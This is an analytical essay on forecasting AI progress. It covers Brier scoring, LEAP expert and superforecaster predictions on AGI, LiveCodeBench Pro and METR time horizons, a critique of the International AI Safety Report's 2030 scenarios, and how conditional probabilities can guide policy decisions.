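A single outcome can't show that 60 per cent was the wrong probability, but a series of forecasts can show whether a forecaster is any good. The Brier score averages the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60 per cent scores $(0.6-1)^2 = 0.16$ if the event happens and $0.6^2 = 0.36$ if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time, so a forecaster with a higher average has done worse than that.

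### What expert panels predicted

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, economists, other specialists, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a LEAP survey from April and May 2026. One question was whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To qualify, an AI system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

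The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance. If it happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the "if". Multiplying the two answers gives a chance of about 40 per cent by 2050 ($0.8 \times 0.5$) and 60 per cent by 2065, so the overall chance passes 50 per cent only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because it combines the medians of two separate questions.)

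The panel's benchmark forecasts have been too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert in late 2025 predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. In earlier research by the institute, both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

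A single LiveCodeBench score is weak evidence that AI reached its expected 2030 ability four years early. A comment on the post points out that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, but three between them. With so few problems, a score of 33 per cent is compatible with a true success rate between about 15 and 58 per cent. The benchmark's problems also change over time, and under the resolution rule a later, lower score doesn't cancel an earlier high one. The forecast was still too low for the question as worded.

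The panel's forecasts of METR's 80 per cent time horizon show a similar pattern. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

Going from a horizon of 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 takes one doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's older trend. But the median expert didn't expect a horizon of eight hours until 2030, which implies a sharp slowdown after 2026, to one doubling every two and a half to three years or so. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028 and the public by 2037.

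This record is a reason to distrust low forecasts of benchmark scores. It is weaker evidence that the panel is too cautious about AGI, which depends on much more than benchmarks. The cases also aren't independent, because a year of fast AI progress can push several scores above their forecasts.

A median can also hide a lot of disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a quarter of superforecasters predicted a score of at least 60 per cent by 2030, nearly twice the median expert's forecast of 33 per cent.

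LEAP's history also shows how the wording of a question can change the meaning of an answer. An early survey described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what share of the panel would later choose each as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as probabilities. But someone who thinks 30 per cent of the panel will choose the slow scenario answers "30 per cent" whether they are 51 or 99 per cent sure of that share, so the answer is not the probability that progress will be slow. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it corrected its report after readers objected.

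### The International AI Safety Report on 2030

Bengio and colleagues write that plausible paths to 2030 range "from incremental or even plateauing progress to rapid acceleration", and that there is little expert agreement on which is most likely. This describes the disagreement fairly, but the range is so wide that only a decline in AI capability by 2030 could count against it.

Four OECD scenarios describe the range in more detail. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 can do many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human support. If progress slows, AI resembles a useful assistant. If it continues, AI can do many professional tasks that take a month. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people in cognitive work. These descriptions are specific enough for a panel to judge in 2030, but Bengio and colleagues don't give them probabilities.

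One version of the stall scenario, in which gains end after 2025 and capabilities stay largely unchanged, is already out of date. Bengio and colleagues put the 80 per cent horizon at 20 to 30 minutes, and by May 2026 it was above three hours. METR revised its method in between, but the revision lowered recent values, so it doesn't explain the increase. Progress could still stall later, so a dated claim would give a probability that, for example, it stalls in 2027 and stays flat until 2030. Bengio and his lead writers have recognised the problem of dates, and *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explains why they began to publish updates between the yearly editions.

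The scenario also attributes the stall to "fundamental limits", but one possible cause it gives is a fall in investment. Investment can recover, so this cause supports the claim that progress "will slow", not that it "cannot" continue. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues write that lower investment would create "a potential ceiling on capability progress". They then explain that gains would depend more on better algorithms. Progress would therefore continue without the extra hardware, so "slowdown" would be more accurate than "ceiling".

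Some of the figures need a baseline. Bengio and colleagues write in one place that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without reaching hard limits, and in another that it will be about 3,000 times today's level if it keeps growing fivefold a year. Fivefold growth gives 125 after three years and 3,125 after five, so the two figures may have different starting or finishing dates. They also estimate that if algorithms improve at the highest estimated rate, the same capabilities will need 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. But their highest rate is sixfold a year, which gives a factor of about 1,300 over four years. A factor of 10 to 100 over that period would require only about 1.8- to 3.2-fold improvement a year.

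Bengio and colleagues' best claim about 2030 is that if the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time keeps doubling every seven months, agents will be able to do well-defined software tasks that take people several days. The claim specifies the task, the success rate and the trend, so readers can check each year whether the condition still holds. Bengio and colleagues also warn that an 80 per cent success rate is probably too low for many jobs, and that scaling laws are "not mathematical guarantees".

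### Can a precise claim be useful for policy?

A minister who asks whether AI progress will slow may have little use for an answer with nine conditions. The minister may also have to decide before any forecast can be checked. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

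A decision often depends only on whether a probability is above some threshold. Suppose a government can spend 10 million pounds on a team to test AI systems for dangerous abilities. If progress continues at its present rate, the team will prevent losses of 100 million pounds, and if progress stalls it will prevent none. The team is worth its cost if the probability of continued progress is above 10 per cent, so two experts who put that probability at 40 and 80 per cent should make the same decision. A statement that progress "could" continue doesn't help, because it is compatible with a probability of 1 per cent.

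Conditional claims also help with rules that must last several years. Suppose a regulator requires safety tests for models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, because models of that size have shown a dangerous ability. If the compute needed for the same ability falls to a third every year, developers will need only about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP after four years, and the rule will not cover their models. At Scher's estimate of 60-fold a year, the same fall would take little more than one year. The regulator can plan to lower the threshold as the measurements come in, even if nobody knows whether the most advanced models will keep improving.

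Forecasters can also ask in advance how much a future observation should change a plan. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute did this in a survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters. As Bengio and colleagues report, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that six years of AI progress would soon happen in two, and superforecasters gave 8 per cent. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18 per cent in scenarios where AI does better than people on month-long research projects. The numbers are rough because there were so few participants, but they give a government reason to review its plans if AI does better than people on such projects.

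A government can plan electricity supply, for example, without choosing one scenario. The median LEAP expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, and the International Energy Agency's projections ranged from 62 to 108. A planner could build for the low end of that range now, reserve land and grid connections for the high end, and build the rest only if sales of AI chips keep growing.

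The advice a minister reads can include only some of the nine answers. "Progress will probably slow by 2030 if investment in chips levels off" gives the probability, the date and the condition in 12 words. An official can put the measure of progress and the resolution rule in a note underneath.
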